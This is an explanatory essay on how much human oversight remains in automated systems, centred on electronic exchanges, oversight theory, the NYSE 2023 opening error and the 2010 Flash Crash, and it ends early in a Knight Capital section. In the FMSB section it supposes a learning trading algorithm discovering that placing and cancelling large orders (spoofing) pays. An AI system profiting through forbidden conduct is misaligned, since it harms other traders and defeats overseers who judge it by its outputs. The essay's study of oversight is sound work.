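# How much human oversight remains in fully automated systems

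## What separates continuous operation from meaningful oversight?

An electronic exchange is a marketplace in which a computer program, the matching engine, pairs buy orders with sell orders. Traders submit orders with a price and a quantity. If one trader will pay up to 101 for a share and another will sell at 100, the engine makes the trade without an employee looking at the orders first, records it and goes on to the next order. Most stock exchanges close for the night, while cryptocurrency exchanges trade around the clock.

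The matching engine is fully automated because it needs no person for any routine decision or action. Continuous operation is a separate property, meaning that a system keeps working without planned breaks, whether or not anyone is watching. An exchange that closes at four in the afternoon can run its whole trading day without a human decision, while a hospital stays open all night even though people make most of its decisions.

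*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI systems as a deliberate activity meant to reduce risk, in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when their judgment, a fixed criterion or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it, so a technician who happens to be in the building does not count. Oversight is meaningful when the people assigned to it can see what is happening, understand it, have the authority to act, and can act in time to change the outcome.

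### Running without people, running without supervision

An exchange's matching engine may pair a million orders between midnight and three in the morning without human help. The exchange can therefore run without people, but whether anyone supervises it depends on who is on shift, what their screens show, and whether they have the authority to halt trading or must call someone who does.

Suppose two exchanges run identical software and receive identical orders, but only one has an operator on duty who can halt the market. On a quiet night, their trading records are identical. The exchanges differ in what would have happened if the engine had started to misprice trades, and a quiet night gives no evidence about that. A long run of trouble-free nights is therefore some evidence about the engine's reliability but very little about the quality of the supervision.

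A room full of people watching screens may provide no supervision if the screens show the wrong things or nobody in the room has the authority to act.

### In the loop and on the loop

The usual vocabulary for the human role in automation comes from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of that vocabulary, traces the image of the loop to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues, which adds a path through a human operator to a circuit of sensors and actuators. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase "human in the loop" has several origins. In aviation it meant a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons it meant a person who must authorise the consequential act, and in machine learning it meant a person whose responses help to train the model.

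In common use, a person in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, while a person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. *Humanwashing* argues that describing a human as in, on or next to a loop does little to show who controls what.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) redefine "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a person's causal role rather than their position. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions without them by default, but they can prevent, change or override a decision, or stop the process. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

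In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens ranked automation by how much authority the machine has. At their level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and then goes ahead. Level 6 is only one step up the scale, but on Baum and Laux's causal reading the human's role has changed in kind. If the person falls asleep, a level 6 system will still act, while a level 5 system will wait for approval.

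Suppose someone watches a trading system attentively all night and never intervenes. If the system needs her sign-off, she is in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. If it does not, her watching changes no actual trade, but it still matters on Baum and Laux's account, because she would have corrected a defective trade. The two exchanges above differ in whether someone would have made that correction.

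The labels apply to a particular decision process, so one person can have several at once. Baum and Laux give the example of an autonomous car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes but chooses its own route. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. For emergency braking, which is over before a human could react, the driver is neither, though someone may still adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. An exchange operator can likewise be on the loop for matching orders and in the loop for reopening a market after a halt, if the software cannot reopen it without her.

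### The person who approves everything

Suppose a cryptocurrency exchange requires an employee to click "approve" before any customer's withdrawal goes out, but the queue is long and he clicks without reading. No withdrawal can leave the exchange without his click, so by the causal test he is in the loop. But he would approve a fraudulent request along with the rest, so his click has no effect on which withdrawals go out.

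Baum and Laux therefore define an overseer separately, as a person who is systematically prepared to monitor operations consciously and intervene, and is in a position to do so, in order to reduce risk substantially. The man who clicks without reading meets none of these conditions. They also hold that oversight is always a role on the loop, even when the overseer has another job in it. This claim is partly a matter of definition, since a careful approver who reads every request and refuses the bad ones also reduces risk, and Baum and Laux have to describe her as one person in two roles. Even without this claim, clicking without reading would not count as oversight. Legal duties of oversight face the same problem, because such a click can satisfy a rule that requires only a person's presence.

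Conscientious reviewers start approving decisions without checking them mostly because there are too many to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and the one that decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high. In a workshop reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI system had given to 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every one and found the method ineffective and frustrating. This evidence is thin because it rests on what four small groups said about an artificial task, but a person checking trades on an exchange would have much less time for each.

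*Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing 2024 reports by Human Rights Watch and Abraham, describes officers who approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. The officers were in the loop, but they mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the target. The account is second-hand, and twenty seconds is the short end of the range.

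### A clerk with a stop button

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this they derive that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

For example, a clerk might work alone overnight at an exchange. Her screen shows the latest prices and the number of orders per second, and a button on her desk stops the matching engine. She is on the loop because the engine matches orders without her and she can halt it.

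Causal power means that an overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only observe has none. Sterz and colleagues also rule out pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. A clerk's stop button may work perfectly and still be a pseudo-option if the rules forbid her to press it before a manager agrees and the manager's phone is off. Delay can also remove causal power. If the bad trades are complete ten seconds after a fault begins, stopping the system after two minutes cannot prevent them.

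Epistemic access means that an overseer knows what state the system is in, what could go wrong, which actions are open to her and what each would do. The clerk has less of this access than she appears to. Her screen would show a flood of orders or a dead market, but it would look normal if a fault executed trades at slightly wrong prices and at the usual rate. She also has to know how her button affects everyone else, because a halt prevents traders who urgently need to sell from doing so. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, only enough to choose an action that reduces the risk.

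Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the overseer's ability to decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it through. Drugs, severe lack of sleep or the tedium of the job can take this ability away. Their example of such a job is supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A clerk who has watched correct prices for six hours is in much the same position, and automation complacency, the tendency to check less when a machine is usually right, makes it worse.

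The clerk has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. She may lack them because of ill will or, more ordinarily, because of the organisation's incentives. If she must write a report after every halt and her bonus depends on hours without interruption, she has reasons to wait a little longer before halting the system. Sterz and colleagues raise a similar worry, that people who must justify each override may stop overriding.

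On this account, the first three conditions together define moral responsibility. A clerk whose button does nothing is therefore not responsible for the night's losses, whatever her contract says. Arrangements like hers assign people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues consider them the most serious failure of badly designed oversight, because they create an illusion of control.

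Sterz and colleagues derive their four conditions from conceptual argument. They do not compare overseers who meet all four with overseers who lack one, and they describe the research on human oversight as mixed. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave "sufficient" vague, since a factory robot may need a stop button while a university admissions tool may need only a way to disregard its advice. The conditions are useful for identifying what a given arrangement lacks, but Sterz and colleagues do not say how much is enough for an exchange at night.

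### Human reasons and human understanding

The clerk is one person, and much of what governs the exchange at night is the work of others who have gone home, so a different account starts from the whole arrangement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* for the debate on autonomous weapons, where diplomats had agreed that humans must keep "meaningful" control but not on what the word meant. They also thought presence in the loop was not enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on controls nothing that matters. They borrow from a philosophical theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. They turn these two requirements into conditions on a system.

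Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the condition about reasons "tracking". It requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and with the facts that bear on those reasons. Across a wide range of circumstances, the system would have to act on a reason if it were present and act differently if it were absent. Good results so far do not establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures.

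An exchange's automatic safeguards can fail to do what its managers intend. Suppose the managers want no trade to result from a typing error. A basic matching engine can't prevent this because it pairs any two compatible orders, so they add a price band, which automatically rejects orders priced too far from a reference price. The exchange now screens orders by their distance from that price, which is usually, but not always, a sign of error. A typing error just inside the band still goes through, and the band rejects an honest order after news that really has halved a company's value.

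The other condition is "tracing". At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Together they have the necessary understanding, but the condition isn't met because no one person has all of it. The same can happen on the exchange if the developers know that the engine misprices a rare kind of order but consider overnight operation the clerk's responsibility, while the clerk accepts that responsibility but believes the engine cannot misprice.

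Tracing can also assign responsibility to an earlier decision. A drunk driver who could not control the car is responsible because he chose to drink. If the clerk slept through the fault because her manager had given her a double shift, responsibility traces back to the manager.

Under these two conditions, a system could be under meaningful human control with nobody on duty, and attentive staff would not guarantee it. The account is weaker on whose reasons count, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open, accepting that a system can be under meaningful control while serving bad ends. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity here. As Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) present his argument in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the system must respond to considerations that really count for or against an action, not just to whatever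 motivates its owner. An exchange that keeps trading through a malfunction because its owner wants the fees would fail this stricter test. But Veluwenkamp himself points out that a reason that counts for everybody cannot show whose system it is. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come with a role, as a duty of confidentiality comes with membership of an institution. This seems workable for an exchange, because its operator has duties to traders that a passer-by does not.

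### Before, during and after

People can control an automated system when they design and configure it, while it runs, and when they review what it did. Faas and colleagues call these stages design time, run time and inspection time. Baum and Laux include them in their causal scheme as three ways of being on the loop, which they call anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous. On the exchange, staff set the width of the price band in advance, the clerk watches at night, and an analyst reviews the log in the morning.

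Only supervision during operation can change a particular decision. Settings and reviews affect the process instead. The band shapes every future trade, and the analyst's findings can improve the next night's trading but not the trades already made. Supervision doesn't have to be immediate. If a system holds its decisions in a batch until someone has read them, Baum and Laux count the reading as delayed supervision because it comes before the decisions take effect, unlike a review of executed trades.

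*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that oversight will shift toward reviewing logs after the fact as systems become more autonomous, since one person can cover far more activity that way than by watching it live. The drawback, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, is that people who look at aggregate performance notice individual harm late. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers at once, with some people correcting single outputs, others looking for slow deterioration across many, and others enforcing legal and contractual obligations. Oversight by a clerk who cannot detect a small pricing fault may be adequate if an analyst will find the fault by morning and the exchange can still correct the trades.

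### Rules written in advance

A defender of unattended trading can make a good argument that control doesn't require someone awake at a desk, because the price band is itself a human decision. People argued over its width, tested it and switched it on, and it acts on every overnight order faster and more reliably than any clerk.

Roorda argued that if commanders follow proper targeting procedures before they deploy an autonomous weapon, it remains under their control even though no one takes part in the attack. Baum and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument, for AI agents that carry out long tasks alone. They start from Sheridan's account, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes, and learns for the next time. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, because attention drifts, and the more a process is automated, the less anyone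 can monitor it without giving up the benefit of automation. Oversight therefore shifts to planning and teaching beforehand and to learning afterwards. The person in charge writes down the purposes of the task, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it must weigh where the rules run out, and the conditions under which it must hand control back to a human.

Much of this is right, and limits set in advance are the only control available for fast decisions. A clerk cannot inspect an order before the engine matches it, and a driver cannot veto emergency braking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person close by in space and time. But they question whether the people who set the limits understand what they are authorising, and they list what a general would have to understand before deploying an autonomous weapon, including the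 presence of civilians and the chance that an enemy tampers with the software.

Limits set in advance also miss cases that nobody foresaw. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that more detailed rules would not fix the problem, because a new fact can reverse the effect of a rule that was sound when it was written. The price band after real news is one example.

Harm that builds up from harmless steps is harder still to catch. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week most of them fall on students who need supervision, which the head would never have wanted. Prices can slide in the same way. If the band rejects any order more than 5 per cent away from the last trade, twenty trades in a row, each 2 per cent below the one before, would all pass and together take a third off the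 price. A circuit breaker, which automatically pauses trading after a large price move, would catch this slide if someone had set it to measure the move from a price earlier in the day.

Another danger is that paperwork replaces control. Baum and colleagues use the term "oversight theatre" for documented limits and regular inspections that satisfy a checklist but don't change what the system does. Baum and Laux count a limit set in advance as oversight only if someone can examine how the system behaves under it and revise the limit. If no one can revisit a choice during the system's life, it is part of ordinary design.

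Baum and colleagues present limits set in advance as a complement to live supervision, and their scheme depends on someone being there when a limit is triggered. A circuit breaker can pause a market at three in the morning without human help, but someone then has to find out whether the price fell because of a fault or because of news, and decide whether to cancel trades and when to reopen. If the person on duty cannot find out the cause or lacks the authority to decide, the market either stays shut until someone else arrives or reopens on a timer with any fault still in place.

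## Who still works at a fully automated exchange, and what do they do?

One job that remains at a fully automated exchange is deciding when to reopen the market after a circuit breaker pauses it at night. Before computers, the people at the centre of an exchange carried out the trades themselves, on a floor. In a 1971 article, "Toward a Fully Automated Stock Exchange", the economist Fischer Black proposed replacing many of them.

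### What Black wanted to replace

Each stock on the New York Stock Exchange then had a specialist, a dealer on the floor who matched buyers with sellers and traded with his own money when there was no buyer or seller to match. Floor brokers carried customers' orders to him. Black wanted a central computer to take over the specialists' work. He expected a network of computers to make trading much cheaper without making prices less stable or being unfair to small investors.

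Regulators had their own reasons to want weaker middlemen. They saw specialists and other market makers as monopolists who took too large a cut, according to Foresight's *Impersonal efficiency and the dangers of a fully automated securities exchange*, a 2011 history that the British government commissioned. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a central market with so many competing dealers that none could become too powerful.

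Trading floors emptied slowly. *The ABCs of Trading on a National Market System* (Mendelson and Peake, 1979) described rival plans to connect the existing exchanges electronically or to replace their floors with a single nationwide computer-assisted market. The exchanges had already begun to connect, and the NYSE kept most of the trading. *Electronic Trading in Futures Markets* (Burns, 1982) reported that floor brokers still traded futures by hand. The London Stock Exchange introduced electronic dealing in 1986, but its dealers kept negotiating by telephone, and it did not adopt an electronic order book until 1997.

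Black (1995) argued in *Equilibrium Exchanges* that dealers would lose money in a frictionless market, so exchanges would have no specialists. Matching engines took over the routine work, but NYSE kept a smaller version of the role. Its Designated Market Makers, who replaced the specialists in 2008, still help run auctions. Defenders of trading floors argue that such people steady a market under stress.

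### One order from start to finish

Suppose someone at a pension fund decides to sell 50,000 shares during the day at roughly the day's average price, and chooses a broker's algorithm to carry out the sale. The order then goes through five steps.

1. The trading algorithm splits the 50,000 shares into small orders and sets the time, price and quantity of each, perhaps with the help of a forecast of the day's trading volume. No person acts.
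2. The broker's automatic checks compare each small order with limits on price, size and total risk, and reject any order that breaks one. No person acts.
3. The matching engine pairs the order with a buyer's, usually taking the best price first and, at equal prices, the earliest order. No person acts.
4. A data feed publishes the price and quantity of the trade. No person acts.
5. A clearing house steps between the two sides, so that each deals with it and not with a stranger. It works out who owes what, and the shares and money change hands, in the United States usually on the next business day. No person acts unless something goes wrong, such as a missing payment.

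Clerks once did the fifth step on paper. In 1968 and 1969 they could not keep up with the growth in trading. Foresight recounts that this "Back Office Crisis" led Congress to ask the SEC for the study that proposed the central market.

People choose the limits and write the software in advance, but nobody has to act between the fund's decision to sell and the delivery of the shares. The steps also depend on one another. In the United States, a central processor combines quotes and trades from all the exchanges into one feed. It also calculates a price band for each share, a set percentage above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses. A wrong price in the feed can produce a wrong band, which can stop trading in a share that had no problem itself.

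### The jobs that remain

The remaining jobs differ mainly in when people act and what they can change. The timescales below are typical. At a small exchange, one person may hold several of these jobs.

| Job | When they act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who test and release changes | Days or weeks ahead, with maintenance outside trading hours | Change the software, restart systems, switch to a backup |
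| Trading operations desk | Within seconds or minutes, during trading | Investigate alerts, adjust controls, call someone senior |
| Officials with authority over the market | Within minutes for a halt, hours or a day for cancellations | Halt and reopen trading, cancel erroneous trades |
| Surveillance analysts | Days to months after the trades | Question traders, refer cases for discipline |
| Clearing-house default staff | Hours to days after a member fails to pay | Take over the member's positions, hedge them and sell them |
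| Trading-firm staff who approve algorithms | Before first use and after major changes | Refuse an algorithm, set its limits |
| Traders who watch algorithms | Within seconds or minutes, while the algorithms run | Withdraw orders, switch an algorithm off |

The operations desk and the officials are separate because an exchange may let its desk adjust a control without letting it close the market. The London Metal Exchange's desk, for example, could adjust price bands. A halt affects everyone who wants to trade, and officials can order one by mistake. The SEC found that on 31 March 2015 the exchange NYSE Arca wrongly stopped trading in 134 securities on every US exchange. The exchange lifted the halt after about 20 minutes but needed roughly two hours to resume its own trading.

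Surveillance analysts cannot change a trade as it happens, but electronic trading leaves them a much better record than a trading floor did. Analysts search this record for conduct such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and quickly cancels them to mislead others. Software can find the pattern, but a person still has to judge whether the trader had an honest reason to cancel. In *Composing the future* (Holland, 2025), the director of market oversight at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) called human expertise and judgement essential, though this is a regulator's opinion, not a measurement of how much the analysts catch.

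Engineers have the least visible jobs, and they have plenty to do. Firms in British wholesale markets reported 170 operational incidents to the FCA in 2025, according to *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives*, a summary by the law firm CMS. Outside suppliers were the root cause of 26 per cent of them. The count covers many kinds of firm besides exchanges and excludes unreported incidents.

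### A day spent watching algorithms

The best descriptions of these jobs come from research at trading firms. For *Markets, Bodies, Rhythms* (2015), Borch, Bondo Hansen and Lange observed and interviewed high-frequency traders, whose algorithms may send orders within millionths of a second. They found quiet rooms where traders discussed code and rarely mentioned the market. One trader hardly looked at the screens showing the market's buying and selling prices. He watched six other screens, which showed his algorithms at work, their code and various graphs.

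Algorithmic traders had little reason to follow the market directly. A microwave signal took about 8 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to New York and back, while a blink takes 300 or 400. Trades happen too fast for traders to judge individually, but they can tell whether an algorithm is behaving as they expect. One manager told Borch and colleagues that nobody could spend three hours away without checking the algorithm. Many traders had a phone application that alerted them to anything abnormal, and they regularly left interviews to deal with an alert.

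Some of these traders worked in a futures market that was open 23 hours a day, so their firms used shifts. Night traders quite often fell asleep. Traders who had written the algorithms found it hard to leave them with someone else, because that person had to understand an algorithm well enough to recognise when it was "out of normal" and call in time. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the sleeping trader lacks self-control and the watcher who doesn't understand the algorithm lacks epistemic access, although both can switch it off.

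Traders also stop their algorithms when nothing has gone wrong. The traders Borch and colleagues followed usually withdrew their orders before important economic figures were released, because the market's reaction was too hard to predict, and resumed afterwards. In *Structured interviews of computer-based traders* (Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra, 2012), senior people in the business also describe stopping an algorithm when the market no longer fits its model or when data arrive late. Weather can cause such delays. The microwave links that carry prices between cities are faster than cable but less reliable in heavy rain, according to research by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that Borch and colleagues cite.

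Once an algorithm has stopped, its traders often find out what is happening by talking to people. The executives Beunza and colleagues interviewed relied on brokers, former colleagues and contacts at the exchanges, and said informal conversations were critical during outages. Some firms also practise for breakdowns. A former chief technology officer told Borch and colleagues that he sometimes shut systems down without warning to see whether staff reacted fast enough and to train new staff to stay calm.

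Smaller firms often run algorithms that larger firms built, and Beunza and colleagues warn that these users may lack the practical knowledge to handle them. One interviewee had asked a fund's head of trading about slippage, the difference between the expected and actual cost of a trade. She answered "zero", then asked whether one hundredth of a per cent would be reasonable. The story is second-hand and comes from someone with a low opinion of such funds, but a person who doesn't know an algorithm's normal slippage would struggle to notice an increase.

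Traders also have to decide when to leave an algorithm alone. Borch and Lange's *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* (2017) describes how traders discipline themselves to keep emotion from interfering with their algorithms. This discipline helps keep a nervous trader from overriding a sound algorithm, but it may also make the trader slower to intervene when an algorithm is faulty.

Beunza and colleagues interviewed only 14 of the more than 60 people they approached, and their research, like that of Borch and colleagues, is more than ten years old. The studies show what the work consists of, but they cannot show how often a trader's intervention prevents a loss.

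### Who answers for the algorithm

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a private body through which banks and other firms write guidance for wholesale markets. Its *AI in Trading* (February 2026) concludes that no AI in trading currently works with full autonomy. Firms mostly use AI for parts of a larger system, such as forecasting prices or choosing where to send an order. Human traders keep the final power to intervene.

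FMSB uses "full autonomy" to mean trading without human supervision or intervention. An algorithm can be fully automated without being autonomous in this sense. FMSB claims that someone is on the loop, but we can infer little from this about how well that person can see what is happening or act.

One case study describes a currency dealer that quotes prices to clients. Language models turn news and analysts' reports into signals of market mood. They are too slow for the later steps, so other models combine the signals with market data to predict prices. A third layer, which includes algorithms that learn by trial and error, sets prices and decides how to trade. Every trade must then pass automatic limits before it goes out. These limits are separate from the AI, so a bad prediction cannot switch them off.

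FMSB expects the inner workings of such models to become harder to explain, and it advises firms to focus on checking outputs. A firm can compare a price forecast with the actual price even if nobody can say how the model produced it. This approach is sensible for forecasts but harder to apply to conduct, because an algorithm can make money, and so look successful, by doing something forbidden. FMSB gives the example of a learning algorithm that might learn, without anyone intending it, that placing and cancelling large orders helps it to trade.

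FMSB wants every AI trading agent to have one clear owner of its code and a business owner who oversees its use and risk. The people responsible also need alerts, performance figures and a way to stop the system. Naming two owners makes it harder for a firm to blame the machine, but it meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition only if at least one owner understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

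In another of FMSB's cases, two dealers use learning algorithms to trade the same corporate bonds. Each algorithm adjusts its prices with limited human input, and both might withdraw from the market at the same moment and make a price fall worse. Neither firm's owners can see the other's algorithm, so they could miss the danger even if they are careful. FMSB acknowledges that this much autonomy would strain the existing rules on testing and controls.

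The review draws on discussions with FMSB's members, and a head of electronic trading at Bank of America chairs the working group behind it, according to FMSB. These people know how the systems work, but they have an interest in the conclusion that existing controls manage many of the risks well. The review has no figures on how often traders intervene or whether they do so in time.

### The opening of 24 January 2023

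People can also cause the failures they are there to prevent. NYSE starts each day with an opening auction, in which software collects orders for a share and finds a single price at which to trade them. On 24 January 2023, NYSE skipped the auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The next day, Markets Media (2023) published a statement in which the exchange blamed a "manual error" in the set-up of its backup system. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), a settlement order whose findings NYSE neither admitted nor denied, gives a longer chain of causes.

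The evening before, staff had turned on the backup trading system for planned hardware maintenance. They later tried to shut it down but ran the commands on the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running. An automatic check of the backup failed at about 11 p.m., both because the maintenance was incomplete and because the backup was still on. Staff knew only about the maintenance, and marked the check as resolved without investigating fully or asking a supervisor.

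After midnight the main system started as usual, so it and the backup were both running. At about 1 a.m. the backup connected to the national price feed before the main system did for the 2,824 securities, and sent a quote for each with a price and quantity of zero. NYSE's software used any quote in the feed as a sign that the security had already opened. Staff discovered the running backup through other alerts, shut it down at 1:48 a.m. and restarted the main system. But another NYSE system had stored the false signs and passed them on again after the restart. By 3:33 a.m. staff believed they had fixed everything.

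At 9:30 the 2,824 securities went straight into ordinary trading. The software cancelled orders meant only for the auction, and the first trades came from the orders that remained. Some were at prices far from those elsewhere in the market. The price bands then formed around those trades, and trading in 84 securities paused almost immediately.

Staff investigated the pauses and correctly found that quotes had stayed at the bands long enough to trigger them. They did not find out why the bands were wrong. They could see whether each security was open, but NYSE had no procedure for checking whether each security's auction had taken place. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all its systems were operational. At about 10:09 staff discovered that some auctions had not taken place, and six minutes later the chief operating officer declared a reportable incident. At 10:53 staff still did not know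 how many securities were affected.

People also handled the recovery. Designated Market Makers reopened the paused securities through auctions, and the exchange cancelled more than 4,000 trades, some of them the next day. It paid over $5.77 million to member firms that claimed losses and later paid a $9 million penalty.

The manual error was the first of several causes. Staff could have found it when a check failed 10 hours before the market opened, and the software would have run the auctions if it had not treated a zero quote as proof of an opening. NYSE now requires a second approval before anyone can mark a failed check as resolved. Its trading system now keeps its own record of which auctions have taken place, and NYSE also monitors the auctions directly.

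### Oversight and upkeep

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, which helps separate most of these jobs into oversight and upkeep. Engineers who replace hardware, install software or restart a system are doing upkeep, as are clearing staff who chase a late payment. A market cannot run for long without this work, but it is a different task from judging whether a system should be running.

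Officials who can halt a market or cancel trades exercise oversight, as do traders who watch an algorithm and can switch it off. Operations staff do too if they can intervene themselves or quickly reach someone who can. People who approve algorithms exercise oversight before trading, if they can later revisit their approval, and surveillance analysts exercise it afterwards. Clearing-house staff who handle defaults exercise partial oversight, since they can limit how far a member's losses spread but cannot correct the trades that made it default.

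Job titles don't always show who does upkeep and who does oversight, because the same employee can do both in one evening. Shutting down NYSE's backup was upkeep, but deciding whether its failed check mattered was oversight, even though the exchange's procedures let staff close the failed check like any other maintenance task. The person giving the second approval acts as an overseer only if they look into why the check failed.

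## Can a person intervene in time?

When NYSE skipped its opening auctions in January 2023, the first trades at wrong prices took place almost as soon as the market opened. Staff discovered the missing auctions 39 minutes later. They had the authority and the tools to act, but by then they could only clean up. A person can prevent harm only if

> time to detect + time to understand + time to get authority + time to act < intervention window

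The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and serious harm. The four steps happen in sequence, so their times add up, and one slow step can make the intervention too late even if the other three are quick.

### Failures that take a second, a minute and an hour

Suppose an alert sounds at the overnight clerk's desk. She needs 20 seconds to notice it, two minutes to work out what is wrong, five minutes to reach a manager who can authorise a halt, and ten seconds to stop the matching engine. With these invented figures, the engine stops seven and a half minutes after the alert.

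If a person has only one second to intervene, she cannot prevent the harm, because it is complete before she notices the problem. Neither training nor a better screen would change that. Only an automatic control, or a check before the software went live, could prevent the harm.

If the window is one minute, she is too slow even without the call to the manager. She would be in time only if the exchange let her halt trading first, which takes 30 seconds, and investigate afterwards. Some of these halts would be unnecessary.

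A person who has an hour to intervene can complete every step and get a colleague's second opinion. The danger is that nobody notices the warning sign within that hour.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) grades autonomous systems on a scale adapted from one for road vehicles. Under partial autonomy, the operator must monitor the system and be ready to intervene immediately. Under conditional autonomy, she can turn her attention away but must step in when the system asks. Under high autonomy, she can leave the system alone in certain circumstances, such as within a particular area. Each grade implies a minimum time for the operator to respond. A system that lets her look away must leave her enough time to look back, understand the situation and act.

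### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The collapse began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets.

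At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It would therefore sell faster when trading increased, even if the price was collapsing. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

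The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in that time, according to *The Flash Crash* (2010) by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. Nearly all of the fall came in the last four and a half minutes, according to figures in FOW's trade-press report *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

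At that moment an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many shares and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets, kept falling afterwards. Some of the selling came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. The SEC's chair testified on 11 May that one fund company had reported trades in five of its funds at a cent or less.

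After the market closed, officials from the stock exchanges agreed on a common standard for cancelling trades. Many other trades at bad prices were not cancelled, according to FOW.

| Time | Event | Automatic or human |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:32 | The fund chooses the size of the sale and the 9 per cent rule | Human |
| 2:32 to 2:45:28 | The fund's contracts reach the market in small orders | Automatic |
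| 2:45:28 | The E-mini pauses for five seconds | Automatic |
| 2:45:33 to 3:08 | The E-mini recovers most of its loss | Both, through traders and their algorithms |
| After the close | The exchanges agree which trades to cancel | Human |

Someone at the fund had 13 minutes to switch off the algorithm, compared with the clerk's seven and a half. But the algorithm was following people's instructions, so its behaviour would not have looked like a fault. A CME employee who reacted to the steepest part of the fall would have had about four and a half minutes to decide whether it reflected real news, on a day when the market was already unusually volatile.

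People still disagree about the causes. The joint report treated the fund's sale as a central cause, along with other firms' algorithms and some obscure ways of submitting orders. In a survey the following month, over 80 per cent of US retail financial advisers mainly blamed overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. Others have suggested faulty trading systems or deliberate manipulation.

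Kirilenko and colleagues argue that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. They studied E-mini trading records for 6 May and the three days before. High-frequency traders were much more likely than traditional market makers to take the last 100 contracts at a price just before it moved, which left slower traders with a worse price. In a calm market, this only speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds. On 6 May, however, these traders were also selling off contracts they held while buyers were disappearing.

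Kirilenko and colleagues suspect that this behaviour makes it more expensive for market makers to stay in the market, so they hold too little in reserve to absorb a large sale. They could not estimate the cost directly because the CFTC closed academic access to the data.

Who could have intervened depends on which explanation of the crash is right. If the fund's instruction caused it, one careful person at one firm could have prevented it that morning. If it came from many firms' algorithms, each working as intended, no firm's overseer could see enough to stop it, and only the exchange could have done so.

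### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of the trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that the causes went back nine years, in a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

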